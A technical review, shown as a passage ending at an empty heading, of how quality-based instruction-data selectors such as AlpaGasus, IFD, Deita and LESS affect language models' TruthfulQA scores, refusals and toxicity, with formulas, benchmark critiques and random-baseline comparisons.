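# What Quality-Based Selection of Instruction Data Does to Truthfulness and Harmlessness

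## Instruction tuning, data selection and the tests used

Instruction tuning is the further training of a language model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and it teaches the model to answer questions and carry out requests. Collections of such pairs can run to hundreds of thousands. Since 2023 researchers have built many methods, including AlpaGasus, Deita and LESS, that give each pair a selection score and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Researchers mostly judge these methods by how helpful the resulting model is, which doesn't show whether it also tells the truth, avoids abusive language and turns down dangerous requests.

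A training pair might consist of the instruction "Explain in one sentence why the sky is blue" and the response "Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue reaches the eye from all directions." The model receives the instruction and predicts the response one token at a time, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the given response more probable. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of data selection, write the loss for one pair as

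$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\sum_{j=t}^{|x_i|}\log P(x_{i(j)}\mid x_{i(<j)};\theta)$$

where $x_i$ is the pair as a string of tokens, $t$ is the position at which the response begins and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Nothing in the expression refers to truth or safety. A confident falsehood is as good a target as a fact, and a refusal of a harmful request is one more response to imitate. What the model learns about either depends on which pairs are in the set, and a selector changes exactly that. The simplest kind that Qin and colleagues describe scores every pair separately, then takes pairs from the top of the ranking until it has filled a fixed budget.

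The argument for discarding most instruction data goes back to *LIMA* (2023), which argued that about 1,000 good instruction-response pairs are enough because a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining. The LIMA team called writing such pairs by hand "laborious", as *ABC Align* (2024) points out, and an obvious alternative is to use a program to select good pairs from an existing dataset.

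The quality of a response could in principle include its safety. Qin and colleagues define a high-quality response as correct, coherent and relevant, and add that many methods also filter out harmful responses. They suggest that reward models could screen out hateful content too, because these models are trained on human preferences to score responses. But they left bias and fairness out of their survey, partly because studies of data selection did not evaluate them.

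### Base models and aligned models

The same thousand harmless examples can have quite different effects on a base model, which has only been pretrained, and on an aligned model, which has also been trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The examples can add new behavior to either model, but they can also erase the aligned model's refusals, which a base model doesn't have.

That last statement is only approximately true, and it is becoming less accurate. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states the usual view, that base models do not refuse harmful requests, although it also found that the internal activation pattern behind refusal in chat models already exists in their base versions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) noted that base models do refuse some harmful instructions. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), a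 Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 undisguised harmful requests, a Llama base model 47.5% and a Ministral base model 29.5%. This is probably because developers now filter pretraining data for safety or mix safety examples into it.

The label "instruct" is also an unreliable guide to whether a model refuses harmful requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). A study of how data selection affects refusals therefore needs to report the refusal rate before tuning, whether the starting model is labelled "base" or "instruct".

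### Win rates

Most selection studies report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tested model's answer to another model's. The judge is usually a strong language model. AlpacaEval works this way. In MT-Bench, which has 80 multi-turn questions, the judge grades the answers.

A high win rate is weak evidence of truthfulness. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models mark answers to hard mathematics problems that a program could mark correctly. The 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 had an agreement score with the program of 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges of open-ended answers normally have no reference answer. They also tend to favour longer answers, so a selector that happens to keep long responses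 can raise the win rate by making the model wordier.

A win rate is also a poor measure of harmlessness, because the prompts are nearly all ordinary requests and don't test what the model does when someone wants a bomb recipe. The scores do track competence. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that chat models' MT-Bench scores have a 78.7% correlation with a general capability score derived from a dozen standard tests.

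### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that many people answer with a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Models that imitate human writing tend to pick up such misconceptions, and in 2021 the largest models were generally the least truthful.

In the original form of the test, the model writes a full answer, and a human or a specially trained judge model marks it. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100% for truthfulness. The test therefore has a second mark for informativeness, and the share of answers that are both truthful and informative is the more useful figure. For the best model of 2021, 58% of answers were truthful, but only 21% were both truthful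 and informative. The human figures were 94% and 87%. Tuning on cautious examples could raise the truthfulness score simply by making the model say less.

The multiple-choice forms need no judge. MC1 sets one correct answer against four or five wrong ones. A program computes the probability that the model assigns to each, and the model scores a point if the correct answer comes out on top. MC2 uses the full sets of true answers $T$ and false answers $F$ to a question $q$, and the score is the share of probability that falls on the true ones:

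$$\text{MC2}=\frac{\sum_{a\in T}P(a\mid q)}{\sum_{a\in T\cup F}P(a\mid q)}$$

The model doesn't write an answer in either case, which can distort its score. *HalluLens* (2025) compared MC1 results for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct with the model's free-form answers. On more than 200 items, about a quarter of the test, MC1 recorded an error where the model may have been factually right. The suggested cause is that a wrong option phrased in the model's usual style can get the highest probability whatever its content. This is a particular problem for research on data selection because, if instruction tuning mostly teaches style, models tuned on different subsets could get different MC1 scores despite having the same factual knowledge.

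Some of the reference answers are also doubtful. One is that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, which was untrue for a while after Thailand decriminalised it. In the original validation, two outside checkers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these disagreements were the checkers' own errors. The original judge for the written form ran on a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Later studies have to use their own judges, which makes their scores hard to compare with older ones.

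Another weakness appears when testers show the model all the options at once, as many now do. The wrong options often paraphrase one another, so a model can score well by picking the odd one out. In January 2025 the TruthfulQA team responded with a two-option version, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which suggests that the extra options had not been helping them. The team concluded that past results were probably valid.

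In the new version, too, a model can often pick the correct answer without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options alone, and it was right 83% of the time. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports a classifier that uses only six surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, and reaches 68.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. The paper's project page ranks this classifier above 16 of the 18 models on one TruthfulQA leaderboard, although those models do see the question. The same team has released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the six features barely predict the correct answer. A selector that keeps many responses beginning with a flat "No" might therefore raise a model's score without making it more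 truthful, although these results don't prove that tuned models gain points through such shortcuts.

Ren and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that MC1 is mostly another measure of accuracy, because it has an 81.2% correlation with general capability among chat models. The TruthfulQA team replied that the score depends on both background knowledge and a truthful orientation, which comes from post-training. The objection is also much weaker when two subsets are used to train the same base model, because both resulting models start from the same pretrained knowledge.

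TruthfulQA remains the default test of truthfulness despite its faults. *TriEval* (2026) uses its multiple-choice form, and *CHORD* (2026) uses the form with written answers. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rate TruthfulQA's saturation as moderate, at 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 6.7 points between the first and fifth models. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, an entry in a Stanford database, lists MC1 as unsaturated, but bases this on 150 models from an old leaderboard. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also reports signs that test questions have leaked into training data. Developers of frontier models have newer options, such as FACTS and SimpleQA Verified, on which Google DeepMind (2025) reported the factuality of Gemini 3 Pro. TruthfulQA can still separate the small open models that selection studies tune, but a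 gain of one or two points on it is weak evidence of improvement.

### Toxicity, harmful requests and over-refusal

ToxiGen is a large collection of machine-written statements, some hateful and some benign, about 13 minority groups. Testers typically prompt a model with the hateful statements, and a classifier labels each continuation as toxic or not. A low share of toxic continuations does not prove that the model would refuse harmful requests, such as one for instructions for making a nerve agent, which contain no slurs and which the classifier would label as non-toxic. Bland or very short continuations also lower the share.

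Tests made up of harmful requests measure refusal directly. HEx-PHI has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories of prohibited use, and SALAD-Bench has about 21,000 questions in 66 categories. Studies report either the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing) or a harmfulness score (a judge's rating of each response from 1 to 5). These measures can give different results, because a weak model that tries to help but produces useless text has a high attack success rate and a low harmfulness score.

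*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) found that a model judge with simple instructions was poor at identifying refusals in hard cases, such as soft refusals, in which the tested model offers advice or an alternative instead of saying no. A refined judge was right on 98.33% of 120 test cases, half of which were deliberately difficult. Even if the judge makes no errors, a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything, and a low attack success rate on plain requests does not show that the model would resist a jailbreak, which is a prompt that disguises the request or otherwise works around the model's training.

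Over-refusal needs its own test, such as XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones ("How do I kill a Python process?") and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A model that answers all the safe prompts may have good judgement, or it may never refuse anything, which is a real possibility for an older base model tuned on data without refusals. Distinguishing these cases requires results on both safe and unsafe prompts.

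### The random baseline

If a model tuned on 1,000 selected examples beats one tuned on the full 52,000, the selection score may not be the reason. Any 1,000 examples might have done as well, because a small set changes the model less. A random baseline, meaning a model trained on a randomly drawn subset of the same size, controls for this effect.

Random sampling is a surprisingly strong baseline. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used a range of selectors to pick 10,000 examples each for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and compared the results with five random draws. Most selectors scored within the range of the random runs, a few scored below the worst of them, and none was significantly better than random. The paper used the Mann-Whitney test, which ignores which task each score came from, so it could have missed a small but consistent gain. *Chasing Random* (2024) found that a selector's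 lead over random sampling often fails to carry over to another dataset, budget or benchmark.

Some selection methods do beat random selection. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), the RDS+ method outperformed random subsets, most clearly when it kept little of the data. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) introduced methods that beat random selection at 8,192 examples, and found that choosing a good method can help as much as doubling the amount of data. Both approaches use samples of the target task to decide what to keep. A general quality score does not use such samples, so these results provide little support for it.

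One run per method is not enough either. For a test of $n$ questions and a score $s$, the usual standard error is

$$SE(s)\approx\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error with a reduced $n$. For a score of 50% on TruthfulQA's 817 questions, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The difference between two such scores, treated as independent, then has a 95% margin of error of almost 5 points. Comparing the two models question by question narrows the margin somewhat. These margins cover only chance variation in the choice of questions, but training results also vary by chance. Akhtar and colleagues note that changing the random seed alone can shift results by a statistically significant amount. A fair comparison therefore requires training on the selected subset with several seeds, and on several random subsets.

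The number of random draws probably matters more for safety than for helpfulness, because refusals tend to be rare in general-purpose data. If refusals make up 0.5% of a dataset, a random sample of 1,000 examples will contain five on average, but one draw may easily have two and the next eight.

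## How the selection scores are computed and what they can detect

What raises an example's selection score determines whether the selected subset contains more refusals or more falsehoods than a random one. AlpaGasus scores an example by ChatGPT's rating of its response. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) uses a language model's prediction errors, Deita uses small models that reproduce ChatGPT's ratings, and LESS uses the direction in which the example would move the model's parameters. Only LESS takes a target from the user, who could aim it at truthfulness or safety by supplying suitable examples.

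### AlpaGasus

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) filters Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 examples. Each has an instruction, sometimes an extra input such as a text to summarise, and a response from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model. The researchers sent every example to ChatGPT and asked it to rate the "accuracy" of the response from 0 to 5. ChatGPT wrote the score on the first line and an explanation underneath. The researchers kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 and tuned LLaMA models on them with the original Alpaca training script.

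ChatGPT scored the examples in half-point steps, so the scale is coarse. A threshold of 4.0 instead of 4.5 would have kept about 39,000 examples. Some 30,000 of these, well over half of the dataset, missed the cut by one step. The selection therefore depends mostly on the difference between a 4 and a 4.5, which the prompt does not define. ChatGPT also gives the score before the explanation, so it can't check the facts in writing first.

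This score can directly reflect whether a response is true, because it rates "accuracy". ChatGPT can mark down a wrong date or an arithmetic error if it recognizes the error. But it has no reference answer, and Chandak and colleagues found that a model grades much less reliably without one. A response that repeats one of ChatGPT's own misconceptions would lose no marks for it. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that strong models write fluent but incorrect responses that people find hard to catch, and ChatGPT may find them hard to catch too.

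The prompt does not mention harm, so a correct and complete recipe for a poison would count as an accurate response. ChatGPT's own safety training might lower the rating, but that would be a side effect of using ChatGPT as the rater.

The filtered data did make the models more helpful. On four sets of test instructions, GPT-4, as the judge, rated AlpaGasus higher than the model trained on all of Alpaca. It also rated AlpaGasus higher than a model trained on 9,000 random examples. In a human study of 160 prompts, AlpaGasus won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64.

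### Instruction-following difficulty

IFD needs no outside rater. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, measure how much the instruction helps a model to predict the response. Let $L(A\mid Q)$ be the average loss per token on response $A$ when the model has instruction $Q$, and $L(A)$ the average loss when it has to predict the same response with no instruction. Then

$$\text{IFD}(Q,A)=\frac{L(A\mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

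A ratio of 0.4 means the instruction removes 60% of the loss, and a ratio of 0.95 means it hardly helps. The method keeps the examples with the highest ratios, on the theory that the model still has to learn how to get from those instructions to those responses. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) interprets the score the same way. Dividing by $L(A)$ matters because some texts are hard to predict whatever precedes them. When Li and colleagues ranked examples by $L(A\mid Q)$ alone, the resulting models did clearly worse than the original Alpaca model.

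Li and colleagues prefer examples with high ratios but discard those with ratios above 1. A ratio above 1 means the instruction made the response harder to predict, which they take as a sign that the two do not belong together.

The full procedure begins with a short round of training to give the scoring model some exposure to instructions. Li and colleagues sort the instructions into 100 clusters by content, take ten examples from each and train the base model on these 1,000 examples for one epoch (a single pass through the data). This model then scores the whole dataset, and the top 5% or 10% becomes the training set for the final model. The final model trained on 5% of Alpaca won 49 of 100 human-judged comparisons against the model trained on the full dataset and lost 26.

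The instructions at each end of the ranking show what the score responds to. In the lowest 5% of Alpaca, the most common requests are to rewrite a sentence (155 examples) and to edit one (89). These instructions already contain most of the words of the response, so giving the model the instruction sharply reduces its loss on the response. Requests to write, generate or create a story account for 261 of the roughly 2,600 examples in the top 5%. A few lines into a story, the next word is easier to predict from the preceding text than from the instruction. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) gives a smaller example of the same effect, in which "Einstein" is easy to predict after "Albert" in a response about a famous scientist, whatever the instruction was.

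IFD doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If a base model has learned the superstition about broken mirrors, the TruthfulQA question about smashing a mirror makes "seven years of bad luck" much more probable, which gives that answer a low IFD. "Nothing happens" may well get a higher one. IFD would then favour the true answer, but for the same reason it would favour an unusual falsehood over a familiar fact. Short factual answers also probably score lower than stories, which are neither true nor false. IFD doesn't measure harm either, so instructions for building a weapon score like any other equally predictable instructions.

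### Superfiltering and the stability of IFD

Scoring a large dataset with a 7-billion-parameter model is slow. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, therefore used GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and skipped the preliminary training. This made the filtering about 20 times faster. They also changed the formula. Instead of dividing losses they divide perplexities, where the perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss:

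$$\text{IFD}_{\text{PPL}}(Q,A)=\frac{e^{L(A\mid Q)}}{e^{L(A)}}=e^{L(A\mid Q)-L(A)}$$

The new score depends on the difference between the two losses, while the original depends on their ratio. Both scores exceed 1 in the same cases, but below 1 they can rank two examples in opposite orders.

GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B rank examples fairly similarly. The rank correlation of their IFD scores, where 1 would mean an identical order, is 0.68 on Alpaca and 0.80 on the WizardLM dataset. They agree much less on the top examples. Their top 5% selections from Alpaca share only 28% of examples, and their top 15% share 49%. Models tuned on GPT-2's selections still beat models tuned on the full data when GPT-4 judged them, so the exact choice of examples doesn't seem to matter much for helpfulness. It could matter more for refusals, because if refusals are rare, two scoring models that agree on about a quarter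 of their selections may keep quite different numbers of them.

IFD can also change when the meaning of an example does not. Fu and colleagues took an instruction to find the average of four integers and replaced "average" with "mean", and the score dropped sharply. This single example doesn't show how common such drops are, but they also found that many response tokens hardly depend on the instruction. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, including the instruction changed the log-probability by no more than 0.01 for about 22% of the response tokens in a GPT-4 version of Alpaca. With two newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the figure was about 28%. If the instruction raised the log-probability of every token in a response by 0.01, the perplexity version of IFD would be 0.99, and the example would rank near the top even though its response hardly depends on its instruction.

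Fu and colleagues' selector, T-SHIRT, scores each example using only the tokens that the instruction affects most. It recomputes the score several times, with small random changes to the example's numerical representation, and prefers examples whose score stays high and steady. This should make the selection depend less on chance, but the new score, like the old one, doesn't measure truth or harm.

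### Deita

Deita combines measures of complexity, quality and diversity. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built these measures in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, starting from the hypothesis that good training data has all three properties.

To measure complexity, they took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, making it harder each time by adding constraints or reasoning steps. ChatGPT then scored the six versions together, because it tends to give nearly all examples the same score when it rates them one at a time. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict these scores from the instruction alone, so that it could rate hundreds of thousands of examples without further calls to ChatGPT.

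They built the quality measure in the same way, except that ChatGPT rewrote the *response* to make it more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed. The quality model receives both the instruction and the response. The selection score is the product of complexity $c$ and quality $q$:

$$s=q\cdot c$$

A program sorts the examples by $s$ and works down the list. It skips an example if its embedding, a vector that represents its content, is too close to that of an example it has already kept, and it stops at a budget such as 6,000. (Liu and colleagues describe the closeness measure as a distance that must stay below 0.9, but the rule makes the set more diverse only if the number is a similarity.)

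The five properties that ChatGPT was told to improve do not include correctness. Adding detail can add errors, and the quality model would still learn to score the more detailed version higher. A correct one-line answer may therefore score lower than a long answer that contains a mistake.

In one of the paper's own comparisons, selecting the longest responses worked nearly as well as selecting by quality score when the data was poor. Liu and colleagues used each method to choose 6,000 examples from a weaker pool of 100,000. The resulting models scored 5.67 on MT-Bench with quality selection and 5.65 with length selection, against 4.93 with random selection. On a stronger pool of 300,000 examples, quality selection had a clearer lead over length, 6.19 to 5.94, so the quality score does measure something besides length.

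Harmfulness could affect the selection score only through patterns the quality model learned from ChatGPT's scores. The complexity model can't distinguish an answer to a harmful request from a refusal, because it never receives the response. It would also rate an elaborate harmful request above a blunt one.

The full method scored 6.46 on MT-Bench with 6,000 examples, compared with 5.84 for a random baseline. Liu and colleagues also tried AlpaGasus's approach on 50,000 examples from the stronger pool, and it scored 5.61, below the random baseline. AlpaGasus's advantage over random data did not carry over to this pool, at least in these runs.

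### LESS

LESS starts from examples of what the finished model should do, and looks for training data that would move the model in that direction. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, derive the score from the effect of one training step. Let $z$ be a candidate training example, $z'$ a target example, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\ell$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest, so the simplest training step moves a short distance $\eta$ the opposite way. To a first approximation, the loss on the target then changes by

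$$\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}})-\ell(z';\theta)\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell(z';\theta),\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\rangle$$

Training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ if the two gradients point the same way, which makes their inner product positive, but it makes the target response less likely if they point in opposite directions. An example can therefore be useful without resembling the target on the surface.

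Putting this into practice takes four steps.

1. **Warm-up.** Xia and colleagues train the model on a random 5% of the data for four epochs and save a copy after each. They use LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, so that the gradients cover less than 2% as many numbers as the full model has. The warm-up turns out to be essential: with gradients from the untouched base model, the average score on three benchmarks was 46.2, against 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 for the full method.
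2. **Gradients of the training examples.** For each saved copy, they compute the step that every candidate example would cause. Language models normally train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step using running averages of earlier gradients. The raw gradient is therefore not the step that the model would take, and LESS replaces it with the Adam step, $\Gamma(z,\theta)$. A random projection then compresses each vector to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the inner products.
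3. **Comparison with the target.** They compute ordinary gradients for the target examples, average them within each subtask and compare the result with every candidate. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the vectors and ignores their lengths, because short responses tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate.
4. **Selection.** Each candidate receives its best score on any subtask, and the top 5% becomes the training set.

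For a single target example, the complete score is

$$\text{Inf}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\eta_i\cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the copy saved after epoch $i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average step size in that epoch. For about 270,000 examples, computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 processor. Trying a new target afterwards takes less than a minute, so adding a safety target to an existing store of gradients would cost very little.

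The main targets in the paper were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TyDiQA (questions in several languages about a given passage) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). With LLaMA-2-7B, LESS beat random selection by 2.6 to 3.7 points on each. Xia and colleagues later added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, using ten random examples from each as the target. They mention that a future version could minimise toxicity and harmfulness.

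The truth of the target answers can thus affect LESS scores, but the scores don't separate truth from style. True answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation much more often than false ones, so a training example could match their gradients because it teaches the model to begin with "No". One comparison suggests that LESS responds to more than surface features. For a Bengali question about a passage, two simpler selectors returned Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, while LESS returned an English example of answering questions from a passage. This shows that the gradients carry information about the type of task, but not whether they also carry information about truth.

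LESS can only rank the examples in its candidate pool, so if none of them teaches the model to refuse, even a perfect safety target will not produce a training set that does. It also scores each example independently, so a hundred copies of one useful refusal would all rank equally high.

### How a refusal would score

Suppose a dataset contains a harmful request with the stock refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a harmless question with a long, helpful answer. The losses in the table are invented to show how the two versions of IFD score these examples. The refusal appears three times because its score depends heavily on what the scoring model predicts after a harmful request.

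| Response | Loss alone | Loss given the instruction | IFD from losses | IFD from perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long helpful answer | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Refusal, if the request makes it much likelier | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Refusal, if the request makes little difference | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Refusal, if the request makes it less likely | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

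The refusal has a low loss throughout because it is a set phrase, most of which is easy to predict once it has begun. If the scoring model has already learned to refuse such requests, the original IFD scores the long answer higher (0.80 to 0.50), while Superfiltering's version scores the refusal higher (0.74 to 0.67). The choice of formula alone could therefore determine whether an example is included in the training set.

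If the request makes little difference, the refusal scores higher than the long answer under both formulas. This seems quite likely with GPT-2, which is older than today's chat assistants and whose training text would have done little to link dangerous questions with polite refusals. A stock refusal also repeats nothing from the request. A refusal that repeated part of it, such as "I can't help you make a pipe bomb", would be easier to predict from the request and would score lower.

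A small increase in loss, from 0.57 to 0.66, can move a refusal from the top of the ranking to automatic rejection. This happens if the scoring model predicts that a harmful request will get an answer, which makes the refusal less likely after the request than on its own. The refusal's IFD then rises above 1, and the method discards it as a response that doesn't match its instruction. IFD doesn't consistently rank refusals high or low, so researchers have to count them before and after selection to measure its effect.

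Whether AlpaGasus keeps the refusal depends on how ChatGPT scores it for "accuracy". ChatGPT might give it a 5 because declining is the correct response to a harmful request, or a low score because the refusal contains no information that could be accurate. The threshold is 4.5, so even a mildly unfavourable score would remove it. Refusals of *harmless* requests would probably score lower, since they are plainly mistaken. AlpaGasus might therefore reduce over-refusal while keeping some justified refusals, but this is a guess about ChatGPT's ratings and would need testing.

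Deita would probably discard the refusal. A blunt harmful question such as "How do I make a pipe bomb?" has no constraints or reasoning steps, so its complexity score is low. The response has no depth, creativity or detail, so its quality score is low too. Deita multiplies the two scores, so if the refusal scored 2 on each and the long answer scored 4 and 5 (again invented numbers), the products would be 4 and 20. A longer refusal that explained the danger and suggested an alternative would score higher. Even if stock refusals scored well, the diversity filter could remove many of them as near-duplicates, depending on how much the requests differ.

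The score LESS gives the refusal depends on the target examples. If they come from MMLU, where the answers are single letters, there is no obvious reason for the refusal's gradient to match theirs. If they are refusals in similar words, the refusal should rank near the top. A needless refusal of a harmless request might also rank there, because the response is the same and only the instruction differs. A safety target would therefore need harmless requests with helpful answers as well as harmful requests with refusals.

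### What else the scores change

A selector can change the mix of subjects in a dataset without anyone intending it. Chen and colleagues found that AlpaGasus discarded 82.25% of the Alpaca dataset overall but 88.16% of its coding examples, leaving 85 out of 718. Their share of the data therefore fell by a third, from about 1.4% to 0.9%. Chen and colleagues blame this reduction for AlpaGasus's failure to beat Alpaca at coding in GPT-4's comparisons. The harm to coding is less clear on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, where the 7-billion-parameter AlpaGasus scored 12.20% and the full-data model 11.69%, a difference of less than one problem.

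The same thing could happen to refusals. If 0.5% of Alpaca's examples were refusals, there would be 260 of them. AlpaGasus would keep about 46 if it removed refusals at the overall rate, and about 31 if it removed them at the rate for coding examples. At the coding rate, refusals would make up a smaller share of the training set than they did in Alpaca. At either rate, the model would train on far fewer refusals, as would a model trained on a random subset of the same size.

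IFD also favours some sources over others. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* applied it to a pool of 5.8 million examples and found a clear bias towards ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Ranking by perplexity instead favoured FLAN, which consists largely of older language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two, but the chart of selected sources and the test results support this version.) In a comparison that selected 10,000 examples from a 200,000-example sample of the pool, IFD had the highest AlpacaEval score of any method, 45.9. But it did badly on tasks that need a brief, exact answer, and its average over seven tests was 38.7, below the 40.9 of random selection.

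That bias towards ShareGPT could affect safety even if the selector doesn't favour safe content. ChatGPT refuses many harmful requests, so its conversations presumably include refusals, while FLAN's short task answers probably include very few. A selector that favours ShareGPT might therefore add refusals to the training set. It would have no such refusals to add from a pool without chatbot conversations.

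How well IFD works can also depend on the composition of the pool. On the stronger pool that Liu and colleagues used, which contains ShareGPT and other chatbot data, IFD scored 5.91 on MT-Bench, about the same as random selection at 5.84. On their weaker pool, which includes FLAN, IFD scored 2.46, against 4.93 for random selection. A safety result for IFD on one dataset therefore does not reliably predict its effect on another.

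### Tests in the original papers

All five papers reported some measure of general ability, and most also compared open-ended answers.

| Selector | Source | Comparisons of open-ended answers | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus | Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 on four instruction sets; human study | MMLU, DROP, HumanEval, BBH |
| IFD | Li and colleagues | GPT-4 and ChatGPT on five instruction sets; AlpacaEval; human study | Open LLM Leaderboard |
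| Superfiltering | Li and colleagues | GPT-4 on WizardLM's test instructions; AlpacaEval; human study | Open LLM Leaderboard |
| Deita | Liu and colleagues | MT-Bench; AlpacaEval; human study | Open LLM Leaderboard |
| LESS | Xia and colleagues | None | MMLU, TyDiQA, BBH, GSM8K, TruthfulQA |

DROP tests reading comprehension. The version of the Open LLM Leaderboard used in the IFD and Deita papers combined MMLU, ARC (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) and TruthfulQA. The table includes no test of toxicity, refusal or over-refusal.

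## Selectors compared on TruthfulQA at equal data budgets

Training a base model on almost any instruction data raises its TruthfulQA score. In studies that also tested the untuned model, random data added between 5 and 13 points. Most selectors score higher than random selection on some base models and lower on others. The selector DS2 beat random selection in every comparison, but its models may have gained by declining fewer questions rather than by answering more accurately.

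### What tuning adds without selection

Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Mining*, made an early comparison that separates the two effects. Their method, InstructMining, predicts the quality of training data from properties that a program can compute. To find useful properties, they put together 129 mixtures of 1,000 examples, trained Llama-2-7B on each mixture and measured the resulting model's loss on GPT-4's answers to 80 instructions. A regression then gave the formula

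$$\log L\propto 0.0274-0.0078\,\text{Rew}+0.4421\,\text{Und}-0.3212\,\text{Nat}-0.1520\,\text{Coh}$$

where $L$ is the loss, Rew is a reward model's score for the response, and Und, Nat and Coh are an automatic rater's scores for how understandable, natural and coherent it is. A lower predicted loss counts as higher quality. The formula therefore favours natural, coherent responses that the reward model scores highly and, oddly, penalises understandable ones. It contains no check of facts.

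Cao and colleagues applied the formula to 100,000 examples from OpenOrca, a dataset of answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Untuned Llama-2-7B scored 38.76 on TruthfulQA. After tuning on 10,000 examples, it scored 51.58 with random data and 48.26 with selected data. With 40,000 examples, the scores were 49.95 for random data and 49.83 for selected data. Tuning added about 10 to 13 points, but selected data scored 3.3 points lower than random data at 10,000 examples, with almost no difference at 40,000.

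The 3.3-point deficit is within the margin of error for two such scores, so it is weak evidence of harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely. The 10,000 selected examples did slightly better than the random ones on the other three tests in the comparison (ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU). The loss on TruthfulQA put their four-test average just below that of random data, at 58.65 against 58.74.

InstructMining's gain is much smaller when measured against random selection than against the untuned model. Cao and colleagues report that training Llama-2-7B on 40,000 selected examples raised its four-test average by 4.93 points over the untuned model. Training on 40,000 random examples raised it by 4.63 points, a difference of 0.30 points.

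The reason random data helps so much is less certain. Much instruction data comes from chat models, which often correct false assumptions in questions, and a model tuned on almost any sample of that data may learn to do the same.

### Deita and its random baselines

Liu and colleagues, who developed Deita, also reported TruthfulQA scores as part of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They trained LLaMA-1-13B and LLaMA-2-13B on 10,000 examples selected either by Deita or at random. With Deita's selection, the models scored 55.03 and 54.57 respectively; with random selection, they scored 57.44 and 44.84. Deita was therefore 2.4 points below random selection on LLaMA-1 and 9.7 points above it on LLaMA-2, and nearly all of this reversal comes from the change in the random baseline.

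The 12.6-point drop between the two random baselines may have occurred because LLaMA-2-13B responds differently to the same kind of data, or because that training run went badly. Liu and colleagues report only one score per baseline, so there is no way to tell which.

On Mistral-7B, Deita scored 59.82 with 6,000 examples and random selection scored 53.59 with 10,000. This favours Deita, but random selection might have scored higher or lower with 6,000 examples. Further training on 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised the Deita model's score to 67.14. This 7.3-point gain is larger than Deita's lead over random selection, even though Liu and colleagues drew the pairs at random.

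### Low-rated data against high-rated data

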